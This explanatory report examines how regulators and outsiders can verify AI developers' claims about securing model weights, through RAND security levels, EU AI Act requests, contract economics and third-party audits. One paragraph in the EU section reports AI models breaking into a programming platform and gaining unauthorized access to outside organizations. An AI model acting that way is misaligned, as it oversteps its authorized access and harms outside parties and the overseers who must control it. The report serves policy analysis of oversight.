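# Verifying AI labs' security claims through audits, penetration tests and breach reporting

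## What AI developers claim about their security

Companies that train advanced AI models make public statements about how well they protect them. These statements appear in safety policies, risk reports and answers to regulators. They range from descriptions of a single safeguard to assurances of protection against whole classes of attacker. Verifying such a statement means checking from outside the company whether the protection exists and would withstand an attack. The European Union legally requires developers of the most capable models to have adequate security, but its regulator still relies largely on what those developers tell it.

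### Model weights

Much of the concern is about model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The weights of a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable models, take up terabytes. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organization RAND, focuses on weights because they combine the results of nearly everything expensive about a model: the data, the algorithmic improvements and the computing power. Reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

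A thief who copies the file skips those costs. He needs only the model's architecture, which he might infer from the structure of the weights, and enough computing power to run the model. RAND estimated that running it costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of text, on average a little shorter than a word). The stolen copy works without the developer's monitoring or restrictions, and the developer cannot recall it. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time.

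The original reason to prevent model theft was commercial loss. Governments now have their own reason, because anyone who stole a model that can find software vulnerabilities or assist with biology would gain those abilities. The large size of model files helps defenders, because terabytes leaving a network are easier to notice than a few pages of source code.

### Attackers and security levels

How much security an AI developer needs depends on who might attack it. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, sorted attacks into five classes by the resources behind them, and defined a security level for each class, from SL1 to SL5.

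| Security level | Attacker the defenses should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals who attack opportunistically |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, such as state intelligence services |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions |

To decide which protections each level needed, RAND listed 38 ways of stealing weights, from exploiting outdated software to bribing staff to military takeover. For each level's attackers, the experts scored each method from 1 to 5 by how likely a single operation was to succeed against an average technology company with only basic defenses. A protection against a given attack generally went into the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1. The chance of success can vary widely between attackers. According to RAND's summary, an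 amateur has a less than 20 percent chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in the software that runs a model, while the most capable state has a more than 80 percent chance.

The experts agreed much more about the three weaker classes of attacker than about the two stronger ones, which matters for any developer's claim to be secure against states. RAND's definitions are also more cautious at higher levels. RAND says an SL3 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, but that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them. RAND offered the levels as guidelines and advised against treating them as a compliance regime.

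RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026), published in August, provides something closer to a checklist for SL3. It lists 262 controls adapted from Special Publication 800-53, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) catalog of security controls. The controls address 31 attack routes that RAND rated highly feasible, and RAND designed them so that a developer could put them in place step by step within six to 12 months. They are meant to protect against organized crime and insiders. Defending against the most advanced states requires more extensive measures. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes purpose-built SL5 facilities with data diodes, devices that let information flow in only one direction.

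### Why outsiders cannot tell

AI developers with strong and weak security can look the same to outsiders. Both publish policies, and both have good reasons to keep the details of their defenses from potential attackers. Economists call this problem hidden action, since a company chooses how much effort to put into security and others who care about that choice cannot see it.

A developer with no reported thefts may have excellent defenses, but it may also have escaped serious attention so far, or have lost its weights without noticing. RAND found that most intrusions by advanced, persistent attackers last for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

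Estimates of developers' security levels are imprecise. The commentary *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026) places developers at roughly SL3 but gives no supporting measurement. In a study of how to protect research insights, RAND said only that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures at the study's lower levels.

The public hears mostly about mishaps. The same commentary recounts three in the spring of 2026 at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. A misconfigured content system revealed information about its Mythos Preview model early, the company accidentally exposed the source code of its Claude Code application, and unauthorized users reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's access. The commentary takes these as signs of a low security baseline. They are fair evidence of carelessness in particular systems, but none of the three accounts involves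 stolen model weights, and they can't show how Anthropic compares with a rival whose lapses stayed private.

### Three kinds of claim

Security claims differ in what it would take to check them. In the simplest kind, a developer states that it uses a particular control, such as requiring staff to log in with hardware keys or allowing only a short list of people to read the model weights. An examiner with access to the systems can confirm this directly. But the confirmation shows little about overall security, because strong protection against one category of attack leaves the others open, and an intruder can choose among them.

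A developer may claim that it meets a particular security standard. An examiner then has to check each control in the standard, such as the 262 in RAND's list, and establish which of the company's systems the claim covers. If a forgotten copy of the model weights sits on a less protected server, an attacker could steal it without facing any of the controls on the main one. How much the claim means also depends heavily on who wrote the standard and which attackers they had in mind.

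Regulators care most about a developer's claim that it would stop a given attacker. This claim is also the hardest to establish, because it predicts how defenses would hold up against an opponent who adapts. Inspecting security controls only partly supports that prediction, and a hired team's failure to break in is evidence about attackers of similar skill. RAND assumed that state attackers have methods unknown to the security experts who would do the checking.

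### A worked example: Anthropic's ASL-3

Real statements often mix the three. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a voluntary framework that ties safeguards to a model's capabilities, included a security standard called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic wrote the standard itself and defined it largely by the attackers it should stop, requiring the company to be highly protected against most attempts to steal the model's weights. "We meet ASL-3" is therefore partly a claim about attackers, although it sounds like a claim about a standard.

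When Anthropic rewrote its security standard in October 2024, the attackers it meant to stop included hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorist organizations, corporate spies, its own employees, and state programs that rely on broad, untargeted techniques. The standard did not cover state programs that target the company specifically with novel chains of attack.

On 14 May 2025 Anthropic changed the list by amending a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. Previously it had expressly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Anthropic put the ASL-3 protections into effect the same month, with the release of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic disclosed the amendment in its public changelog, but a reader who knew the October definition and saw only the ASL-3 label in May would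 have thought the company was claiming more than it was.

The ASL-3 label is also easy to confuse with SL3 on RAND's scale. SL3 is meant to stop insiders as well as crime syndicates, whereas ASL-3, after the amendment, excludes the insiders who are hardest to stop.

Developers also make claims about individual controls, which are easier to test than the label. *Closing the AI Security Gap* identifies two such controls in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. One is binary allowlisting, which RAND places at SL4 and which lets machines run only programs the company has approved in advance. The other is a limit on how fast data can leave the network, which would slow the theft of a very large file. This limit only partly meets SL4, because Anthropic enforces it in the network and RAND's SL4 calls for enforcement in hardware. An inspector could verify these facts about both controls without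 judging whether Anthropic would withstand a foreign intelligence service.

Anthropic later reorganized the policy. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from 24 February, has no chapter for the ASL-3 security standard and moves the discussion of safety levels to an appendix. Its main parts are a Frontier Safety Roadmap and a series of risk reports, with provisions for external review. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective 8 July, keeps that structure. In explaining the changes, Anthropic said that some safeguards it had envisaged for more capable models, such as high robustness against misuse by state-level actors, would probably be difficult or impossible for one company to achieve alone. This admission is useful to a regulator because it shows a limit on what the company says it can deliver by itself. The new format also relies more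 on disclosure, so it matters more whether external reviewers see enough to contradict the company.

### What a regulator gets by asking

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to secure both the model and its physical infrastructure. A voluntary Code of Practice adds detail on matters such as outside security reviews and deadlines for reporting incidents. The European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the Act's security duties on 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal questions on 24 August, under the heading "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

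Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests from the EU. Probably only some of them had to answer questions about model theft. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), which summarizes reporting by the news site Euractiv, describes a copyright questionnaire for the 30-odd firms and separate security questions for selected developers of the most advanced models. Those developers had to describe their cybersecurity and physical safeguards, including measures to keep people or other AI systems from stealing a model. The European Commission also asked what access they give outside evaluators and how they follow up on the evaluators' safety recommendations.

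In July OpenAI acknowledged that its models had broken into a popular platform for programmers during security testing, and Anthropic reported that its models had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations.

The Commission at first named no recipients. In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told the German news agency dpa in an interview that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms (Rhein-Zeitung, *KI-Angriffe*, 2026). Companies with inadequate safeguards can face fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Failing to answer, or answering inaccurately, can bring a separate fine, according to the law-firm bulletin WSGR Data Advisor. The AI Office may also demand access to models, order corrective measures and question staff, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI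 companies to combat deepfakes* (2026).

By November the companies had replied and the AI Office was analyzing their answers. These answers are further security claims, more specific than the public ones and riskier to falsify. The fine deters false answers only to the extent that the AI Office could recognize them, and The Next Web reported that the enforcing unit had 36 people when its powers began.

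Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. In those cases, a questionnaire cannot obtain the information. The Commission had just sent OpenAI and Anthropic a second round of questions. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that these included how many incidents had occurred and how the companies had changed their security practices in response. It also summarizes an open letter whose signatories objected that the Act's most demanding duties rest on self-declarations and urged the EU to build the capacity to verify them.

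### Channels for checking a claim

Older industries have had to close the same gap between statement and practice, and RAND has studied nuclear, chemical and health-care regulation for lessons that might carry over to AI. A regulator, customer or investor who wants more than a developer's word could draw on the following channels:

- Audits, in which an outside examiner compares a developer's controls with a standard.
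- Penetration tests and red teams, in which authorized attackers try to get in.
- Mock attacks under government supervision, on the model of those at nuclear plants.
- Breach reports, in which a developer notifies an authority of a security incident.
- Whistleblowers, who disclose what they have seen from inside.
- Legal liability, which attaches a cost to false statements about security.
- Government clearance and certification, as defense contractors undergo.
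- Access logs and hardware attestation, which produce records that are hard to falsify.
- Cyber insurance, where an insurer with money at stake assesses the defenses.

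## Why security effort is hidden from regulators

An AI developer continually decides how much effort to put into security. It can hire more people to look for intruders, make its researchers work on slower, locked-down machines, or do neither. Economists have studied such hidden actions for half a century, mostly in insurance and employment. Their results help in judging whether an audit, a breach report or other evidence is likely to change what a developer does.

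### What hidden action means

Holmstrom's *Moral hazard and observability* (1979) sets out a standard model of hidden action. An agent chooses how much effort to make and bears the burden of it. The outcome depends on both effort and chance. The principal cares about the outcome but sees nothing else, so it cannot be sure whether a bad result came from low effort or bad luck. Hart and Holmstrom, in *The theory of contracts*, include a regulator controlling firms among the relationships with this structure. Here the developer is the agent, security effort is the action, and the outcome is whether someone steals the model weights.

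A developer may also know from the start that its systems are badly built or that its managers care little about security, while the regulator does not. Hart and Holmstrom call this separate problem adverse selection. A regulator could screen developers, for instance by licensing only those with a competent security team, but managers could still cut that team's budget a year later. Hart and Holmstrom use "hidden information" more narrowly, for cases where the principal sees the action but not the circumstances that would show whether it was the right one. For example, a regulator might know that a developer spent $50 million on security without knowing whether its systems needed $20 million or $200 million.

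Sometimes people can see effort but can't prove it. Hart and Holmstrom describe contracts in which both sides know the quality of the goods but can't prove it to a court, because quality has too many dimensions to write down. They note that a clause requiring quality to be "good" may be almost meaningless. The EU's requirement that security be adequate has a similar weakness. An official might visit a developer, become convinced that the developer's security is poor, and still have no evidence that would support a fine. An intelligence agency might know of an intrusion from a source it would never reveal in court. In these cases the regulator needs a more precise rule, or evidence it can show to a judge.

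### Why a developer might do too little

According to one argument, a developer that follows its own interests will protect its model weights less than society would want. The developer bears only part of the loss from a theft, because theft also harms people outside the company. Protection is costly, and later events reveal little about how much of it there was. Each of these steps is open to objection.

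The harm to outsiders depends on what the thief could have done without the theft. If anyone can download a model of similar ability, or if the stolen model will soon be obsolete, the theft adds little harm. These are good reasons to worry less about the theft of older models, but much weaker ones for a model with dangerous abilities that no freely available model has.

Developers have strong commercial reasons to protect their weights, but those reasons cover only their own losses. They may be weakest for the thefts that could harm the public most. If an intelligence service secretly uses a stolen model to attack other countries, the developer loses no customers, and if nobody discovers the theft, its reputation doesn't suffer either.

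Some protection, such as hardware login keys, is also cheap enough that a sensible company would buy it without regulation. The argument concerns more expensive measures, especially those that slow research or delay a product. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says that many frontier developers invest substantially in safety and security. This is consistent with the argument, which is only that developers will invest too little.

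The last objection is that regulators could ignore effort and simply penalize thefts. Harris and Raviv (1979) found two situations in which monitoring an agent's actions brings no gain. In one, the outcome reveals what the agent did. In the other, the agent is risk neutral, meaning that it cares only about average gains and losses, so it will choose the right level of effort without supervision if it bears the whole loss. A large company may be close to risk neutral for moderate sums. But it can bear the whole loss from a theft only if it can afford to pay and someone notices the theft, and advanced attackers can stay hidden for years.

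Published reports by outside assessors do not fully solve the problem. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that draw on non-public information. Readers of a favorable report may not know whether someone softened or withheld a bad finding.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer is choosing between low and high security effort for the coming year. High effort costs an extra $100 million and cuts the chance of theft from 30 percent to 10 percent. A theft would cost the developer $200 million and the rest of society $2 billion. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones.

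High security effort cuts the chance of theft by 20 percentage points, which saves the developer $40 million on average. The effort costs $100 million, so the developer declines to make it. The rest of society would have gained $400 million on average, so the developer's choice leaves society as a whole, including the developer, $340 million worse off.

A fine for theft could change the decision. The developer is $60 million better off with low effort, so the threat of a fine has to make high effort worth at least $60 million more. If a quarter of thefts are ever detected, the chance of a fine is 7.5 percent with low effort and 2.5 percent with high effort. The fine must therefore be about $60 million divided by 5 percent, or $1.2 billion. In general:

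fine needed = net saving from low effort ÷ (chance of a fine with low effort − chance of a fine with high effort)

Illinois's new law on frontier developers caps penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Even if Illinois charged $3 million for every detected theft, high effort would become only $150,000 more attractive. The comparison is a little unfair to Illinois, because the violations Levi and colleagues list are failures to publish documents, commission audits and report incidents, not thefts. The EU's ceiling for inadequate safeguards is 3 percent of worldwide turnover, which would be $1.2 billion for a company with turnover of $40 billion.

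The $1.2 billion is also only the smallest fine that would change this one choice. A common rule in the economics of law sets the size of a punishment, multiplied by its probability, equal to the damage done. Here the fine would be $8 billion, because a one-in-four chance of paying it equals the $2 billion of harm to others. Friedman (1981), in *Reflections on Optimal Punishment*, showed that this rule and the principle of "enough punishment to deter" are both special cases of a more general rule that accounts for the cost of changing the level of punishment. Under that rule, the right expected punishment can be higher or lower than the damage.

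Fining developers for thefts has other drawbacks. It punishes the victim of a crime, and even a developer that made the high effort would pay $30 million a year on average. A $1.2 billion fine also gives developers a strong reason not to look for intruders. The calculation also assumes that effort doesn't affect detection, but a developer with better monitoring will probably discover more of the thefts it suffers.

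### Which evidence is worth having

If thefts are a poor guide to effort, a regulator can look for other evidence. Holmstrom concluded that a second signal, in addition to the outcome, allows a better contract "if and only if it is informative", meaning that it reveals something about effort that the outcome does not. Economists call this the informativeness principle.

In symbols, let *x* be the outcome, *y* the signal and *a* the agent's effort. The signal is uninformative when the joint probability of *x* and *y* splits into two parts:

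f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) × h(x, a)

When the probability splits into two parts, and effort appears only in the part without the signal *y*, someone who already knows the outcome learns nothing more about effort from *y*. If the probability doesn't split this way, using the signal can make both parties better off, however noisy it is.

Holmstrom illustrated this with a repairman whose effort affects how long a machine keeps running. The machine can also break because of a component he does not control. If the owner can find out which component failed, the best contract pays the repairman more when the failure was outside his control. Investigating a theft of model weights could serve the same purpose. A theft that used a flaw the developer had left unpatched for months is much stronger evidence of low effort than one that used a method unknown to any defender.

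In this example, a clean record is also weak evidence of high effort. A regulator that initially considers high and low effort equally likely should put the probability of high effort at about 51 percent after a year with no detected theft. It would take about 44 consecutive years without a detected theft for the odds of high effort to reach ten to one. If every theft were detected, it would take about nine.

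The informativeness principle applies only to signals that are free to obtain and use, and it doesn't show how valuable a signal is. Holmstrom also noted that an informative signal may bring no improvement if only certain kinds of contract are possible, and a regulator with capped fines faces roughly that constraint. Dye and Sridharan (2005), in *Moral Hazard Severity and Contract Design*, studied an agent who must both work on a project and announce honestly when it is finished, much as a developer must both protect its systems and report incidents. They found that whether a signal belongs in the contract depends on how severe the control problem is as well as on how informative the signal is. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* re-examines the principle without the original proof's mathematical shortcut of considering only small changes in effort. That may matter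 for security, where developers often have to choose whether to undertake a large program at all.

The principle is most useful to a regulator for ruling out evidence that looks the same whatever the developer does. Such evidence is not worth collecting, even if it is free.

### Measurement can divert effort

Informative evidence can still do harm if it covers only part of the job. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss proposals to pay teachers based on their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect creative thinking and writing to teach the basic skills the tests measured. Their model supports this concern. When tasks compete for the same attention, a stronger reward for one draws effort away from the others. The harder the other tasks are to measure, the weaker the reward for the measured one should be, and sometimes the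 best contract is a fixed wage.

In a simple version, a developer divides its effort between a measured task *m* and an unmeasured task *u*. Its costs depend on the total, *m* + *u*, and the regulator's reward is *r* × *m*. Moving an hour of work from *u* to *m* leaves its costs unchanged and earns it *r*. The developer's only reason to stop moving work to *m* is its own interest in *u*.

An inspector can easily count how many computers have up-to-date software or how many staff have completed security training. It is much harder to measure how carefully analysts examine suspicious network traffic, or whether engineers have tracked down every copy of the model weights. If large penalties depend on the counts, managers may move people from work that is hard to measure to work that is counted. A broad standard such as RAND's list of 262 controls measures more of the work, but an examiner can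 still confirm that a control exists more easily than that staff use it well.

How serious this is depends on whether the tasks compete. An accurate inventory of machines helps both the people who install updates and those who look for intruders, so rewarding the inventory could improve both kinds of work. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest remedies other than weaker incentives. One is to restrict competing activities directly. For instance, a ban on copying weights to researchers' laptops is easier to enforce than a duty to handle the weights carefully. Another is to give easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. A developer could keep its intrusion hunters separate from its compliance staff, with a budget that managers cannot divert before an inspection.

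### Occasional inspection

A regulator does not have to observe effort all the time. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974) analyzes the trade-off between the probability and size of punishment. For a risk-neutral offender, the deterrent is the probability of conviction multiplied by the fine. The state can therefore halve the probability, double the fine and deter the same number of offenses while spending less on enforcement. Taken to its limit, this reasoning implies very rare convictions and enormous penalties.

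The table applies the formula from the worked example to different ways of triggering a fine. In each case, high effort costs the developer $60 million more than it saves.

| What triggers the fine | Chance of a fine with low effort | Chance of a fine with high effort | Fine needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft, when a quarter are detected | 7.5% | 2.5% | $1.2 billion |
| Theft, when all are detected | 30% | 10% | $300 million |
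| An accurate inspection with a one-in-ten chance of happening | 10% | 0% | $600 million |
| An accurate inspection every year | 100% | 0% | $60 million |
| An annual inspection that often errs | 60% | 20% | $150 million |
| A questionnaire that every developer passes | 0% | 0% | No fine is enough |

A regulator that inspects developers annually needs a much smaller fine than one that waits for thefts to come to light, even if the inspection misses 40 percent of developers with weak security and wrongly fails 20 percent of those with strong security.

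Becker himself gave reasons not to rely on rare, severe punishment. People with judicial experience commonly believed that offenders respond more to the chance of conviction than to the penalty. In his theory, this implies that offenders like taking risks and that the state should keep the chance of conviction well above zero. He also noted that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is very harsh. A government might similarly hesitate to impose a ruinous fine on a developer whose models its own agencies use, and a developer that expects this hesitation has less reason to fear the fine.

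Regulators also have to decide whom to inspect. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, studied a firm that knows its own returns and an investor who can learn them only through a costly audit. In the best fixed arrangement, the firm pays a set amount without an audit unless its returns are low, in which case it is audited and pays less. The audit checks the claim that benefits the firm. Townsend also found that random audits can do better than a fixed rule. His model only partly fits AI security, because it concerns hidden returns rather than hidden effort and assumes that audits are always accurate. It still suggests checking developers that report strong defenses, since the report benefits them. Nearly all developers would report strong defenses, which makes random selection attractive.

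Inspecting developers only after something goes wrong would be cheaper, and Holmstrom observed that such arrangements are common. But this would miss every developer that had a model stolen without anyone discovering the theft.

### Four tests for a channel of evidence

These results suggest four tests for any channel through which a regulator might learn about security effort.

Regulators can learn about a developer's security effort from a test only if careful and careless developers fail it at different rates. The larger the gap, the more they learn. They learn nothing from a test that everyone passes or everyone fails, however demanding it is.

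A developer could fake evidence of good security by tidying up one set of systems for a visit and leaving the rest alone. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite a similar case from 1989, in which a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave students the answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating. Evidence is hard to fake when the cheapest way to produce it is to do the security work. If instead a convincing display costs $5 million and real protection costs $100 million, the regulator should expect developers to put on displays.

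A regulator that learns of weak defenses before model weights are stolen can order repairs, but a developer can't recall weights after a theft. Late evidence can still deter lax security if the developer expects it to bring a penalty, though a fine several years away matters less to managers who may have left by then. Evidence also goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks, because AI systems change so often.

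Each channel for verifying security effort requires paying inspectors, takes up the time of the developer's security staff, and risks leaking details of the defenses to an attacker. In the worked example, society gains a total of $340 million a year from high effort, so it would not be worth spending more than that on any channel. The practical limit may be much lower, because the staff who answer an inspector's questions are often the ones who would otherwise be looking for intruders.

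## Third-party audits

An audit is an outside examination of whether a company's stated controls exist, work as described and meet a standard. Businesses have long used audits to check one another's security, and Illinois will require the largest AI developers to be audited every year from 2028. How much a regulator can learn from an audit depends largely on what the auditors are allowed to examine and who pays them.

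### What an auditor checks

Suppose a developer has a rule that anyone who leaves the company loses access to the model weights within a day. An auditor can confirm that the rule exists by reading the policy. A more careful auditor will also ask whether the rule would work if everyone followed it. For example, if the system that closes accounts takes its list of leavers from the payroll, contractors who leave will keep their access. To check whether the rule worked all year, the auditor can pick people who left at different times and compare each person's last day with the date their account closed.

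A developer can write a policy in an afternoon, so having one is weak evidence of security effort, much weaker than a year of closing accounts on time, which is harder to fake.

Auditors usually check only a sample of such records. If 5 percent of departures broke the rule, a random sample of 25 would miss every violation about 28 percent of the time, and a sample of 60 would do so about 5 percent of the time. Sampling therefore works well for finding common failures but poorly for finding a single forgotten copy of the model weights.

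### SOC 2 and ISO 27001

Companies that buy software often ask the seller for a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate. An accounting firm issues the SOC 2 report, using criteria written by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. In a Type I report, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the seller's controls were in place and suitably designed on a particular date. A Type II report also covers whether the controls operated effectively over a period, usually three to twelve months, and describes the auditor's tests and any failures those tests found.

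ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. To earn a certificate, a company must show that it has an orderly process for identifying risks, choosing controls and correcting problems. The current version lists 93 controls, and the company explains which it uses and why it leaves out the rest. A certificate normally lasts three years, with shorter audits in between. It is good evidence that the company manages security, but weaker evidence that it accepts only small risks.

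Neither scheme requires the auditor to attempt a break-in or specifies which attackers the controls should stop. The company also chooses which systems the audit covers, so an AI developer could obtain a clean Type II report that covers the service its customers use but not the machines that store the weights. Brundage and colleagues call this problem a "boundary mismatch". They note that at least two frontier developers have lost AI research secrets to theft. A regulator that receives a SOC 2 report should first check which systems it covers.

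In September 2013, an assessor certified that the American retailer Target met the payment card industry's security standard, which is more prescriptive than SOC 2 or ISO 27001. Intruders entered Target's network that November. A 2014 staff report for the US Senate's commerce committee, *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach*, describes how they used a login stolen from a refrigeration contractor and took about 40 million card numbers. Target's monitoring software detected their malware and raised alarms that staff did not act on. The breach is a good reason not to treat a certificate as a prediction of future security, though one breach can't show that certification is useless, since uncertified companies may do worse.

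### AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier developers. The levels measure how much confidence an audit provides, not how secure the developer is, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a developer's security is terrible. The proposal covers misuse and unintended model behavior as well as the theft of weights. Its cost estimates are very uncertain.

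| Level | Duration | Main access | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited assurance) | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through an outside interface, plus written statements and a few internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | At least several months | Partial access to the inside of key systems, security documents, records of past incidents, interviews across departments | $1 million or more |
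| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | All models, any system or decision, all relevant staff | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | Everything in AAL-3, plus hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, auditors take the company's statements largely at face value. They can discover that a developer has no policy on who may read its weights, or that the policy contradicts other documents, but they are unlikely to discover that staff ignore it. Some other fields would not count such a brief examination as an audit. Brundage and colleagues still treat AAL-1 as a starting point, because it provides more evidence than a company's own assessment.

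AAL-2 auditors use company documents to guide their work but base their conclusions mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They repeat some of the developer's internal tests, compare decision records with written policy and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. This should reveal negligence and basic failures of security controls. But the auditors assume that the areas they sampled are representative and that nobody is deceiving them, so a developer that hid a poorly protected research system could pass.

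At AAL-3, everything the company does is in scope unless the parties agree otherwise. The auditors watch major decisions as they happen, and their certificates stop being valid when something important changes. They directly verify all material parts of the company's information security. This would catch most concealment if the monitoring tools work and at least one auditor is honest and competent. Brundage and colleagues concede that a very skeptical party still would not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high.

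AAL-4 assumes that the developer is trying to cheat and has ample resources to do it. Several independent teams would inspect facilities at short notice, and staff who disclosed hidden computers could collect a bounty. Technicians would take apart samples of the hardware to look for tampering. This level is modeled on the verification of arms control treaties, and it would probably need government involvement and possibly auditors with security clearances.

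In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. One technical obstacle is that auditors cannot rule out a secret training run without a trustworthy account of how the developer uses all its computing power, and no reliable method for producing one exists yet. Auditors also need a way to examine sensitive models without being able to copy them. The nonprofit OpenMined has tested software for this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small systems outside commercial use.

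The other obstacle is institutional, because AAL-3 requires accredited auditors who can commit for years, an oversight body to inspect their work, and someone other than the developer to pay them. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but only if major investment began soon. For now, they recommended AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 for the most advanced developers.

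A thorough audit of weight security alone might be feasible sooner, because much of the difficulty at the higher levels comes from detecting hidden training runs or deceptive models. Checking who has read the weights over the past year is closer to ordinary security work, at least if the developer is not falsifying its logs.

### Audits in law and policy

The existing and proposed schemes differ in whether an audit is compulsory and in what the auditor compares the developer's security with.

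| Scheme | Who needs an outside examination | What weight security is compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers, annually from 2028 | The developer's own framework |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nobody | The state law covered by a voluntary audit |
| EU Code of Practice | Companies that sign it | A security goal the developer defines |
| FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress | Large frontier developers | The developer's own framework, which a licensed verifier also assesses at the very largest companies |
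| White House Accord | Six companies, by voluntary promise | No legal standard |

#### Illinois

Illinois was the first US state to require audits of frontier developers. Its senate approved the bill 52 to 5 and its house 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits only of frontier developers whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A well-funded lab with few sales would be exempt, even if its model weights were valuable enough to steal.

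Each large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased model weights from theft or tampering by outsiders and insiders. An auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explains any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls in detail.

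An Illinois audit therefore covers weight security, but it checks the developer's practices against the developer's own promises. The law doesn't specify which attackers the defenses should stop or which controls a developer needs. A company that promised only to restrict the weights to authorized staff could pass with defenses that a crime syndicate would defeat. Developers also have reason to promise less, because promising all 262 of RAND's SL3 controls would give an auditor far more to criticize, and the state can fine a developer for breaking its own framework. Publishing the framework partly counters this, since customers and researchers can see when a promise is weak.

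The law requires the auditor to be competent and to have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. It does not expressly require expertise in computer security, so an auditor who knows a great deal about dangerous model behavior might know very little about how spies get into a network.

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the text that the Illinois legislature passed requires the developer to publish both a summary and a redacted copy, and to send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management and homeland security agency. Law firms have described the publication rules differently. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* mentions a "high-level summary", which is less than the text requires.

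Brundage and colleagues expect an AAL-2 audit to cost about $1 million, which is also the law's cap on a first penalty. The fine alone may not be enough to get a developer to commission a thorough audit, although most large companies would also want to avoid a public lawsuit by the attorney general.

#### California

California has begun to organize a market for voluntary AI audits. SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, tells a state agency to develop criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. The bill's author called it a "first-in-the-nation framework", according to Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The signed text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) states that no developer has to hire a verifier or undergo an audit. When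 deciding whether to suspend a verifier, the agency must consider lapses in the verifier's own cybersecurity.

The second law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of the controls that AI companies need to comply with state law. California already requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework, so a voluntary audit could examine weight security much as a compulsory one in Illinois would.

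Legislators relaxed the independence rules in AB 1405 before passing it. According to the summaries in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final summary mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting such a job while working on the audit. An auditor who hopes to work for a developer afterwards therefore has some reason to judge it leniently.

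MLex (2026) called the two laws a first step toward the infrastructure for future audit requirements. The California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature" at a legislative hearing reported by Citizen Portal, arguing that AI auditing still lacks objective standards and that a registry without them would encourage work of questionable quality. This is a fair criticism of the registry, which can show that an auditor has met formal conditions but not that its audits find problems. It is a weaker reason to wait, because SB 813 gives the state a process for identifying standards before the registry opens.

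#### The EU Code of Practice

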